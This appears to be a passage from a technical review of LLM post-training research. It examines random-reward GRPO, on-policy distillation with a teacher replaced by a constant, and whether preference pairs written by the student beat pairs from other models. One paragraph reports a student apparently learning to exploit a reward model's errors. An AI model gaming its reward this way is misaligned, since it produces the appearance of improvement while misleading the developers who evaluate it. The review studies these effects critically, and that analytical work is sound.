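The two datasets with wrong answers on the rejected side scored about half a point higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers more easily than learning to imitate correct solutions. The differences are too small to establish this, so it remains a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

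The experiment gives little support for their further conclusion that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. When both answers are right, or both wrong, nothing in the design as described makes the chosen solution better reasoned than the rejected one, so these datasets are close to shuffled pairs. Wrong answers also tend to come from worse reasoning, so reversing the pairs should have reversed the reasoning signal too and made the student worse. If the gains are real, they seem more likely to have come from something unrelated to quality.

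Another experiment in the paper has the same problem. Lee and colleagues took pairs in which an s1-32B solution was preferred over an s1-3B solution, rated their reasoning, and trained on the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in rated quality. This raised accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points, and 5,000 selected pairs worked about as well as all 16,500. They recommend selecting pairs by step coherence. But if nearly any pairs help this student, 1,000 random pairs might have worked as well. Training on a random subset of the same size would test this.

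### Rewards decided by a coin flip

The best-known no-information result comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the student's answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the training weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weight and lowers that of the rest. The rewards thus rank the student's own answers, and no other model's text enters.

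*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correctness check with four progressively worse substitutes. One rewarded answers that matched the student's most common answer, right or wrong. Another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong one. A third rewarded any response with its answer in a box, and the last rewarded each response with probability one half, regardless of content. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained.

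| Reward given for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The student's most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (coin flip) | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip raised MATH-500 scores by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. The substitute rewards changed scores there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

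The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the wrong-answer and box rewards. Two OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat with all rewards except the correct ones, and Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards. Smaller models benefited less from coin-flip rewards, even within the Qwen family.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 35% without. Training on coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the same gain without training, raising the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening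 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, since Llama doesn't have this habit.

It is less clear how random rewards can strengthen a habit, since rewarded and unrewarded answers are equally likely to contain code and the updates should cancel on average. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 60% can rise to 72%. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens more, and repeated random updates move the student towards what it already tends to write.

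Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found support for this in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more probable at the start. But when they trained language models using GRPO with random rewards, performance rose with one random seed and fell with another. Performance stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the true average gradient, as theory predicts.

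Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores often rose with clipping turned off and could fall with it on, which is hard to reconcile with clipping as the main cause. They also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times larger than the clipping correction, but this is weak evidence because the ordinary updates average to zero, while a small bias in one direction adds up.

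Their own explanation is that stronger students benefit more. They show that random rewards destroy, on average, a learning signal of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ for a student with $n_c$ correct answers in a group of $G$. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given. It can explain why a strong student's scores fluctuate less, but not why they would rise.

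Memorisation of test problems is another possible explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark released later, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

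Chen, Li and colleagues respond that memorisation can't fully explain the gain, since random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but didn't help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. However, they also report that the distilled model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their result therefore shows that memorisation isn't enough to produce the gain, but leaves open whether the gain can occur without it.

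Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement only brings the student back to the score the untrained model gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers of this kind, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompts.

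The wrong-answer result also relied on some labels that were actually right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels and found that at least 16% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. After they removed these, the student trained on the remaining labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, and about the same as when rewarded for boxing its answers. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. Truly wrong labels therefore still raise this student's single-attempt score, but apparently by teaching format.

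These disputes are about what caused the gain on MATH-500. Whichever explanation is right, the gain did not come from information in the rewards, because the rewards were coin flips and contained none.

### A teacher replaced by a constant

Similar doubts apply to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and a teacher then scores each of its tokens. The score for token $y_i$ is

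$$s_i = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token after the prompt and the response so far. The score is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, asked whether students need these scores. Their main student was Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer, switched off.

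They first measured how often the teacher's scores were wrong. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect student response and looked at the scores on the tokens of the final boxed answer. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative on a correct answer or positive on an incorrect one. A 4B teacher was wrong 30.6% of the time, a 30B teacher 34.7% and a 235B teacher 50.6%. The largest teacher gave negative scores to about 97% of answers whether they were right or not, so the sign of its score barely indicated whether an answer was correct.

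Next, they trained one student only on responses with wrong scores, one only on responses without them, and one on all the responses. All three improved at similar rates and reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024.

This is weaker evidence against the teacher than it sounds, because the measurement covers only the final answer. A flawed derivation naturally leads to a flawed result, so a teacher that assigns that result a high probability is predicting the text well. A response also counts as wrongly scored because of its answer tokens, but the teacher's scores on the thousands of tokens before them may be good, and the student trained on "wrong" responses still received all of those scores.

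More than half of all tokens had scores within 0.0001 of zero, mostly tokens that the student was already sure of. Training on tokens it was sure of had no effect, even when Ding and Zhang replaced the scores with random numbers. Training on only the 20% of tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability worked as well as training on all of them. In a more telling experiment, they discarded the teacher and gave each of these low-probability tokens a score of −0.5, and the student improved about as much as it had with the 4B teacher. With a constant of +0.2, its responses became very short and garbled within 40 steps.

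Ding and Zhang argue that the useful part of the teacher's signal is the suppression of improbable tokens. Suppose the student gives three next words probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and samples the third. A negative score pushes that word down and distributes an upward push of the same total size over the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so nearly three quarters of it goes to the 70% word. The student becomes less likely to start a line of reasoning to which it assigns low probability. When several words are about equally probable, pushing down the sampled one spreads probability over the others. This preserves alternatives, including sentences that begin with "wait" or "but" and reconsider an earlier step.

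Their method based on this idea, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), makes the negative score larger where the student is less certain. The table gives accuracy averaged over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Outside information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | None | 9.6 |
| On-policy distillation from the 4B teacher | Teacher's scores | 22.2 |
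| GRPO | Correct answers | 24.8 |
| OPSA | None | 35.8 |
| Untrained, thinking on | None | 35.2 |

The last row shows that switching on the student's own thinking mode, with no training, gives practically the same score as OPSA. On AIME 2024, the average response grew from about 4,500 tokens to 15,300 with distillation and 23,200 with OPSA. When Ding and Zhang left out the positions where a word like "wait" was among the top candidates, most of the OPSA gain disappeared. These results suggest that the student recovered a way of reasoning it already had, much as Qwen2.5-Math returned to writing Python.

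Longer reasoning can't explain all of the improvement, because Olmo 3 7B Think already reasons at length and still gained between 5.3 and 5.5 points on each of the three competitions with OPSA. Ding and Zhang tested no models above 9B, and they expect less benefit for models whose output is already very concentrated. They also concede that their method may do little to extend what a student can solve.

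*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that it matters which part of a response the teacher scores. Scores on the early and middle parts helped most, while training on late parts could leave the student worse than before. If any push against improbable tokens were enough, the choice of part shouldn't matter much. The paper attributes the difference to less reliable feedback once the student has moved far from anything the teacher would write, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors in the scores don't affect the student.

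Teachers also help on problems that the student can't solve. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher replaces the student's token at selected points while the student is writing. Accuracy on problems that only the teacher could solve alone rose from 6.5% to between 57.5% and 66.6%, depending on how often the teacher stepped in. The experiment involves no training, but it shows that the teacher's choices contain information that the student lacks.

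*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) responds to Ding and Zhang more directly. It uses synthetic tasks in which the experimenters control which facts and skills the teacher has that the student lacks. Students acquired the teacher's extra skills but not its extra facts. A constant could not have taught them a skill that only the teacher had, so Ding and Zhang's result probably holds where the student already has the ability that the benchmark measures. *Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes that the effects of random rewards depend on how well the untrained model already does the task.

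### Choosing a control

| Control | If the gain survives | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | It didn't depend on which response was better or who wrote it | The direction of the labels matters |
| Shuffled or equal-quality pairs, random rewards | It is neither distillation nor preference learning | The student needed the information in the labels |
| A constant in place of the teacher's scores | A gain of that size doesn't require the teacher | The teacher's scores contributed something |

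When the preference label also identifies which model wrote each response, a drop in performance after reversing the labels can't separate distillation from preference learning. Reversing the Olmo 3 pairs would train the student away from both the better responses and Qwen3 32B, so both explanations predict a drop. The test is more informative when one model writes both responses, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues' reversed run came close to this, since the student and a smaller related model wrote the responses. Blank and colleagues reversed pairs to study sycophancy.

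Experimenters can also remove only part of the information in a teacher's signal. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) compares the teacher's signal when the question is included and when it is left out. A signal that barely changes probably reflects general habits of language rather than the specific problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies a model that teaches itself using hints, uses material from a different problem as its control.

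Every comparison of training methods needs at least one control run whose training signal carries no information, because the untrained student is the wrong baseline. Correct rewards raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points over the untrained model, but by only 7.7 points over the same model trained on coin-flip rewards. The two baselines give the same result for a Llama or OLMo model that gains nothing from coin flips, but nobody can know that before doing the control run. The control needs the same prompts, number of updates and rule for picking the final model as the real run. It also needs several seeds, since Oertell and colleagues saw random rewards both raise and lower the same model's score. Another control takes less compute because it requires no training. It tests the untrained student with its best prompt and its thinking mode on, and in two of the experiments above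 it would have accounted for most of the gain.

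## Pairs written by the student compared with pairs written by others

If the student writes both responses in every pair, it has no text from a stronger model to copy, and only the ranking can bring in outside information. This is a stricter control than using a weak teacher, which may still beat the student on some benchmarks.

A gain from on-policy pairs therefore shows that the student can improve at this stage without a teacher's text, but it doesn't show preference learning. The students in the coin-flip experiments also trained only on their own answers, so an on-policy run still needs a shuffled-label run for comparison. The student may also be drawing on text it imitated during SFT, and the judge may be a stronger model.

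Developers more often ask whether on-policy pairs, which the student writes itself, beat pairs from other models. Suppose a student gains 10 points from its own pairs and 5 from a teacher's. The 10 points didn't come from that teacher's text. But we can't tell from this comparison what produced the 5-point gain from the teacher's pairs, or whether the teacher's text had anything useful in it, because several other things change along with the author.

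### What changes along with the author

In the idealised setting, it shouldn't matter which model writes a pair's responses, as long as the same model writes both. The end point derived earlier for judged pairs depends only on the judge's rewards, $\beta$ and the student's starting point, so it is the same for any model that can produce every response. Any difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, or from pairs whose two responses have different authors.

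Real datasets by different authors differ in at least four ways. A stronger author writes better responses on average. The quality gap within a pair also changes, because it depends on how much the author's responses vary. Two responses from one model usually share a style, while responses from two models differ in many ways unrelated to quality. Authors also write different sets of responses, including some that the student would almost never write.

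Huang and Goyal measured some of these differences. They trained two small chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on five datasets with the same UltraFeedback prompts. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, in hundredths. The distance is the difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained student assigns to the two responses. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for Llama-2-7B.

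| Who wrote the pair | Who ranked it | Gap | Distance | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | – | – | – | 12.6 / 14.2 |
| The student | Reward model | 2.8 / 4.2 | 32 / 120 | 22.4 / 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 1.7 | 92 / 85 | 15.9 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 2.1 | 159 / 176 | 15.5 / 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one response each | Reward model | 2.0 | 226 / 228 | 14.1 / 20.0 |
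| The same responses | Nobody: Gemma always wins | 1.0 | 226 / 228 | 13.3 / 10.3 |

Llama-2-7B did best when trained on its own pairs, by 6.5 points. Those pairs also had the widest gap and by far the smallest distance, so which model wrote them may not be the reason. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better on Gemma's pairs, which had a smaller distance than its own. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored higher with its own pairs (18.9 against 15.9). The single-author datasets had a further advantage because each of their pairs joined the best and worst of five responses, while the two-author pairs used one response from each model.

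Huang and Goyal combine these measurements into a ratio of the quality gap to the total difference between the responses. The ratio correlates moderately (0.59) with gains on AlpacaEval 2. When they re-selected pairs with a high ratio from responses they already had, Llama-3.2-1B improved with all three response pools they tried. Some of the benefit people credit to on-policy data is therefore available without changing the source of the responses.

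The last two rows of the table use the same text and differ only in how the responses are ranked. The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so the fixed rule that Gemma always wins reverses about 30% of the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.2-1B gained 5.9 points with the reward model's labels and lost 3.8 with the fixed rule. On Arena-Hard, the fixed rule did better for the same student, at 14.9 against 13.6. For Llama-2-7B, the reward model's labels did better on both benchmarks. The Olmo 3 pairs and Geng and colleagues' weak pairs also use a fixed rule, which probably worked better there because the two models were further apart in quality or shared a family.

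### Crossing authors with judges

A cleaner design varies the author and the judge separately. The student and a stronger model each write several responses to the same prompts, and the experimenter pairs each response with another by the same author. The experimenter then ranks each set of pairs twice, once with an informed judge and once by coin flip, and trains a fresh copy of the student on each of the four resulting datasets. If the student learns from the ranking, the informed judge's rankings should produce a better model than the random ones, whoever wrote the text. If the stronger model's text helps apart from the ranking, its pairs should produce a better model than the student's pairs under the same judge.

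Pairs written by a single model hide most distillation, because whatever the two responses share roughly cancels in the DPO update. The design therefore also needs pairs with one response from the student and one from the teacher. The experimenter can use these to build one dataset in which the teacher's response is preferred half the time, so that authorship doesn't predict the label, and another in which it is always preferred. If the two datasets have the same quality gap, the extra gain from the second is a fair estimate of distillation.

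The experimenter can match the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the length of the responses, and the number of samples used to produce each pair. Coverage is harder to match, because a stronger author is useful partly for writing responses the student can't. Each published comparison implements only part of this design.

### Early evidence for on-policy training

Two papers from 2024 argued that the source of the responses matters, and neither relied on a stronger teacher. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorted training methods by whether they sample new responses from the current student and whether they push down the probability of some responses. DPO on a fixed dataset pushes down the probability of some responses but doesn't sample new ones, and SFT on the chosen responses does neither.

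They compared these methods on problems ranging from toy choices between actions with known rewards to training on UltraFeedback. Sampling from the student and pushing down bad responses each helped, and using both helped more than either alone. Both mattered most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. When it often wrote good ones, SFT could be enough. As the paper's title implies, the student's responses needn't be good, since a method that pushes down bad responses can use them too.

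A reward model trained only on the original preference data ranked the new samples, so the on-policy methods had no extra outside information. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly methods with sampling or a downward push concentrate probability on a few good responses. Xiao and colleagues explained DPO's advantage over SFT in much the same way.

Sampling helps with rare responses because it is repeated as the student improves, as in the four rounds of the earlier three-type example. Many experiments described as on-policy collect the student's responses once, before training starts, so they get none of this benefit.

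Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline runs trained on the responses in an existing preference dataset. Their online runs sampled new responses from the current student, and a preference model trained on that same dataset ranked them. Both used the IPO loss, a variant of DPO's that pushes the gap between the two log-probability changes towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. A separate "golden" preference model, standing in for true preferences, scored the results.

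The comparison was between students that had moved equally far from their starting point, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This addresses a problem in the idealised analysis, where a student's score depended on when training stopped. On all four datasets, scores rose and then fell as the student moved further away, and online training reached a higher peak. Its advantage was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and general chat.

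Tang and colleagues then tested explanations for the advantage. Neither wider coverage nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained it. The advantage persisted with larger models and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses. Generating the offline dataset with a model close to the starting student did help offline training.

They also found that the offline students were better than the online ones at picking the better of two responses, but wrote worse responses. A student can evidently learn a ranking without improving from it, so an experimenter can't confirm preference learning just by checking that the student gives more probability to the chosen responses in a held-out set.

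These results are good evidence that on-policy training can have an advantage unrelated to copying, since the rankings in both arms came from the same data. They are weaker evidence about current practice, where the off-policy text usually comes from a much better model. Tang and colleagues also caution that they didn't use the strongest models of the time.

### Student text on one side of the pair

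Several well-known designs put the student's text on only one side of each pair, so they don't work as a control for distillation.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) starts from the idea that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible except in quality, because any other difference gives the student something irrelevant to learn. To create such pairs, a stronger model lightly revises the student's response, and the revision becomes the chosen one. The paper also tests a "stronger preferred" arm, in which the stronger model's response is always the chosen one. Huang and Goyal cite that arm's poor results as agreeing with their own fixed rule.

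The revised pairs do not necessarily involve less distillation than the "stronger preferred" pairs, even though they contain far less outside text. The two responses in a revised pair differ only in the stronger model's edits, so the student can lower its loss only by learning what the stronger model changed. The share of text that comes from a teacher is therefore a poor guide to how much the student learns from that teacher.

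Lambert and colleagues found that adding on-policy pairs to the Tülu 3 data gave a better average score than off-policy pairs alone. The student wrote only one of the two responses in each on-policy pair, so this ablation can't separate the effect of using the student's text from the effect of pairing it with another model's.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* follows the Tülu 3 procedure with the same student. For 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback prompts, the student wrote eight responses, a reward model picked the best, and that response replaced one of the two in the pair. According to the paper, the student's responses were the rejected ones, and the chosen responses stayed the same.

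| Chosen responses | Share of on-policy pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (mean score −0.93) | 0 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Poor (mean score −4.18) | 0 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

When the chosen responses were good, adding a small share of on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 5 points but lowered TruthfulQA by about 2. When they were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was less than 2 points. That smaller gain may be overstated, because the baseline's scores match the paper's scores elsewhere for a dataset with worse chosen responses. Another run in the paper does use chosen responses with a mean score of −4.18, and it scored 26.7. Measured against that run, the gain would be 1.0 point.

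The paper concludes that on-policy data amplifies good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones. Distillation would produce the same pattern. With $\beta = 1$, training on pairs where an outside response is chosen over the student's own turns an idealised student into a copy of the outside source, so these pairs should help more when that source is better. The improvement from adding "on-policy" data could therefore come from the student imitating the outside source better.

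### One judge and three authors

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the crossed design because it keeps the judge fixed. The judge, PairRM, is a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters. It relabelled UltraFeedback's pairs and ranked pairs of the student's own responses. When the student was the SFT version of Zephyr, the paper added a third source of pairs, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. The table shows changes in the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The second column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the student's responses to UltraFeedback's.

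| Student | Judge prefers the student | Score before | UltraFeedback pairs | Llama-3 pairs | Student's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6 | +3.1 | – | +9.5 |
| The same, after a round on UltraFeedback | 66% | 27.7 | +0.1 | – | +12.8 |
| Zephyr | 40% | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| The same, after a round on UltraFeedback | 66% | 20.8 | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8 | +0.2 | – | −1.6 |

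Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback's, but after a round of training on UltraFeedback, it gained more from its own. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training, an early one in which the student needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and a later one in which it needs good responses. To tell which stage a student has reached, they test whether the judge prefers the student's responses or the dataset's, and train on the preferred set.

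Their rule predicts most of the results, but it simply measures relative quality. Llama-3 writes better responses than most of the models in the UltraFeedback pool. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* estimates that weaker models wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses. Phi-2's responses are much worse than the pool's. So "on-policy data works best for advanced students" may only mean that students do best with whichever source is better. When Sharma and colleagues swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both did slightly better on the pairs made for Mistral, the stronger model, which fits this reading.

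Zephyr's results with Llama-3's pairs are harder to explain by the quality of the text. Llama-3 started far ahead of Zephyr, at 24.6 against 8.1, yet its pairs helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did. The idealised formula predicts this, because both responses in each pair came from the same model, so that model's strengths cancelled, and the same judge ranked both datasets. This may be the clearest case in which better text made no difference with the same judge and pairing method.

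UltraFeedback's pairs improved Zephyr more than twice as much, but the evidence about why is ambiguous. Different models wrote the two responses in each pair, and the chosen responses tend to come from better models, so some of the gain may come from distillation. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute it to diversity, which they measure as the difference in log-probability between the two responses. Huang and Goyal treat the same quantity as noise and find it harmful. Both could be right if large differences help a student with little post-training but harm a finished chat model. An experiment could separate diversity from distillation by using pairs from many models, balanced so that each model's responses are chosen as often as they are rejected.

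In the second round, training on Zephyr's own pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate 4.0 points higher than training on Llama-3's, although the two models were by then of similar quality. This apparent advantage for on-policy text depends entirely on the length adjustment, since the unadjusted win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

### Testing the claim that source matters more than quality

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, make the strongest claim about on-policy data. They took 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data and translated them into six other European languages. For each prompt, the student wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. They trained each student, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, on its own pairs,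 either one language at a time or all languages together, and tested them on 32 benchmarks in seven languages.

They then repeated the procedure for EuroLLM-9B with pairs written by aya-3B. No language improved by more than 1.7 points, whereas EuroLLM's own pairs had raised Italian by 3.6. They conclude that the difference comes from the source of the data, not its quality, whichever model supplies the off-policy text.

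The experiment can't support that conclusion, because aya-3B is the only outside source of pairs they report and it is the weaker model. Their own reward model scores aya-3B's responses lower than EuroLLM's in every language. They also sampled EuroLLM at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1, and the lower temperature makes a model's responses to the same prompt much more alike. If they reused those samples, aya-3B's pairs probably had a narrower quality gap as well.

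Averages over the seven languages, calculated from the paper's tables, put the difference in perspective.

| Student | Author of the pairs | Mean change, one language at a time | Mean change, all together | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | EuroLLM-9B | +0.7 | +0.4 | 10 of 14 |
| EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B | +0.1 | +0.2 | 8 of 14 |
| aya-3B | aya-3B | 0.0 | +0.1 | 7 of 14 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the claim. Pairs from aya-3B were on-policy for aya-3B but helped it no more than they helped EuroLLM. The simplest explanation is that these pairs could do little to improve any student's scores on these benchmarks. They did have some benefit, since one judge preferred the trained aya-3B's open-ended answers to the untrained model's 55% to 66% of the time, though a second judge did so 47% to 55% of the time. The paper reports no such comparison for EuroLLM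 trained on aya-3B's pairs.

The largest changes also come mostly from single benchmarks. When EuroLLM trained on one language at a time, the average advantage of using its own pairs came entirely from Italian, and the two sets of pairs did equally well on average over the other six languages. The Italian gain came almost entirely from a jump from 52.6 to 62.0 on a translated version of MMLU, and that jump disappeared when the student trained on all languages together. The 1.7-point gain from aya-3B's pairs was in Danish, and nearly all of it also came from one benchmark, a test of word meanings.

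The difference is more consistent on six reading comprehension tests, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. In both training regimes, EuroLLM's own (on-policy) pairs raised these scores by 1.8 points on average, while aya-3B's pairs lowered them slightly. The on-policy pairs led to higher scores than aya-3B's on all six tests in both regimes. On the other 26 tests, the two sets of pairs performed about equally on average.

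Who wrote the pairs made a difference, but perhaps not to how well the student reads. The reading tests reward overlap with the exact wording of the reference answer, so a student can score higher by phrasing its answers differently. Plain SFT on the translated data also raised all six reading scores when the student trained on one language at a time, even though it lowered the overall average in six of the seven languages.

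Another result in the paper counts against its claim. If the source of the responses were what mattered, responses sampled from the student throughout training should work at least as well as responses collected from it beforehand. On the Danish tests, continual sampling left EuroLLM within 0.2 points of its starting score, while the fixed on-policy dataset raised it by about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to exploit the reward model's errors. They could sample only 16 responses per prompt in this run instead of 64, and they call the result suggestive.

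The reverse swap would be a better test. If aya-3B improved more on its own pairs than on EuroLLM's, with the same temperature and quality gap, that would support the claim. EuroLLM's text is better, so a difference in text quality would favor the opposite result.

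## Styles and traits inherited from the models that wrote the pairs

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as in the Olmo 3 pairs, a student model may learn the first model's habits, such as putting the final answer in bold, instead of what makes a response better. These habits can also help researchers find out where a gain came from, because traits that nobody selected for can reveal which models the student learned from.

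### How well one habit predicts the label

Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses bullet points 70% of the time and the model that wrote the rejected ones uses them 30% of the time. A classifier checks only for bullet points. If just one response in a pair has them, it picks that response, and otherwise it guesses at random. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), only the chosen response has bullet points, so the classifier is right. In 9%, only the rejected response has them, so it is wrong. It guesses correctly on half of the remaining 42%, which brings its accuracy to 70%.

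Curci and colleagues prove the general rule. If the two models show a habit with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, and write independently of each other, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

The classifier can use the habit to tell chosen responses from rejected ones whichever model has it more often, so only the size of the difference matters. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write them. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the difference. Suppose the chosen model uses some symbol in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. A dataset with equal amounts of mathematics and chat shows no overall difference, yet a student that can tell the two apart could predict the label correctly 80% of the time.

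Small differences between two models' habits can together make their responses easy to tell apart. If a habit appears in 60% of one model's responses and 40% of the other's, it identifies the first model's response in a pair only 60% of the time. With ten unrelated habits of this kind, picking the response that shows more of them is right 81% of the time, and with fifty, 98%. DPO's ideal end point uses all of these differences at once, since it depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a response.

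Authorship is just as easy to detect in real data. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset in which people compared two models' descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. A classifier based on word counts identified which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time. A second classifier, which received only the names of the two models and the lengths of their descriptions, predicted people's preferences about as well as 7B judges trained on the full text or the video. It scored 65.8 out of 100, and the best trained judge scored 67.2. When people preferred a description by the model that usually loses, the trained judges still chose the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. Authorship may be a fair clue to quality here, since some models probably do describe emotions better. The models' win rates in this dataset ranged only from 32% to 79%,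 whereas in pairs like Olmo 3's the same model wins every time, so authorship is a much more reliable shortcut there.

### One pair of models against many

Curci and colleagues tested whether the shortcut does harm. They started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of two models from one family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows how DPO changed OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks.

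| Training pairs | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |

The five single pairs average −0.14. Six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did worse on average with a single pair. They gained 2.2 points on seven benchmarks from the original data and lost 0.4 points when Qwen3 4B's responses were preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. About half of that difference comes from IFEval. Mistral 7B is an exception to the paper's conclusion that single pairs consistently do worse, since it gained slightly more from the Gemma pair (0.80) than from the original data (0.52).

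Two measurements suggest a shortcut. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which training raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, adjusted for length. It was about 27% higher with single-pair data, although the students scored lower on benchmarks. The researchers also trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as boxed results and bullet points, but not length. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair.

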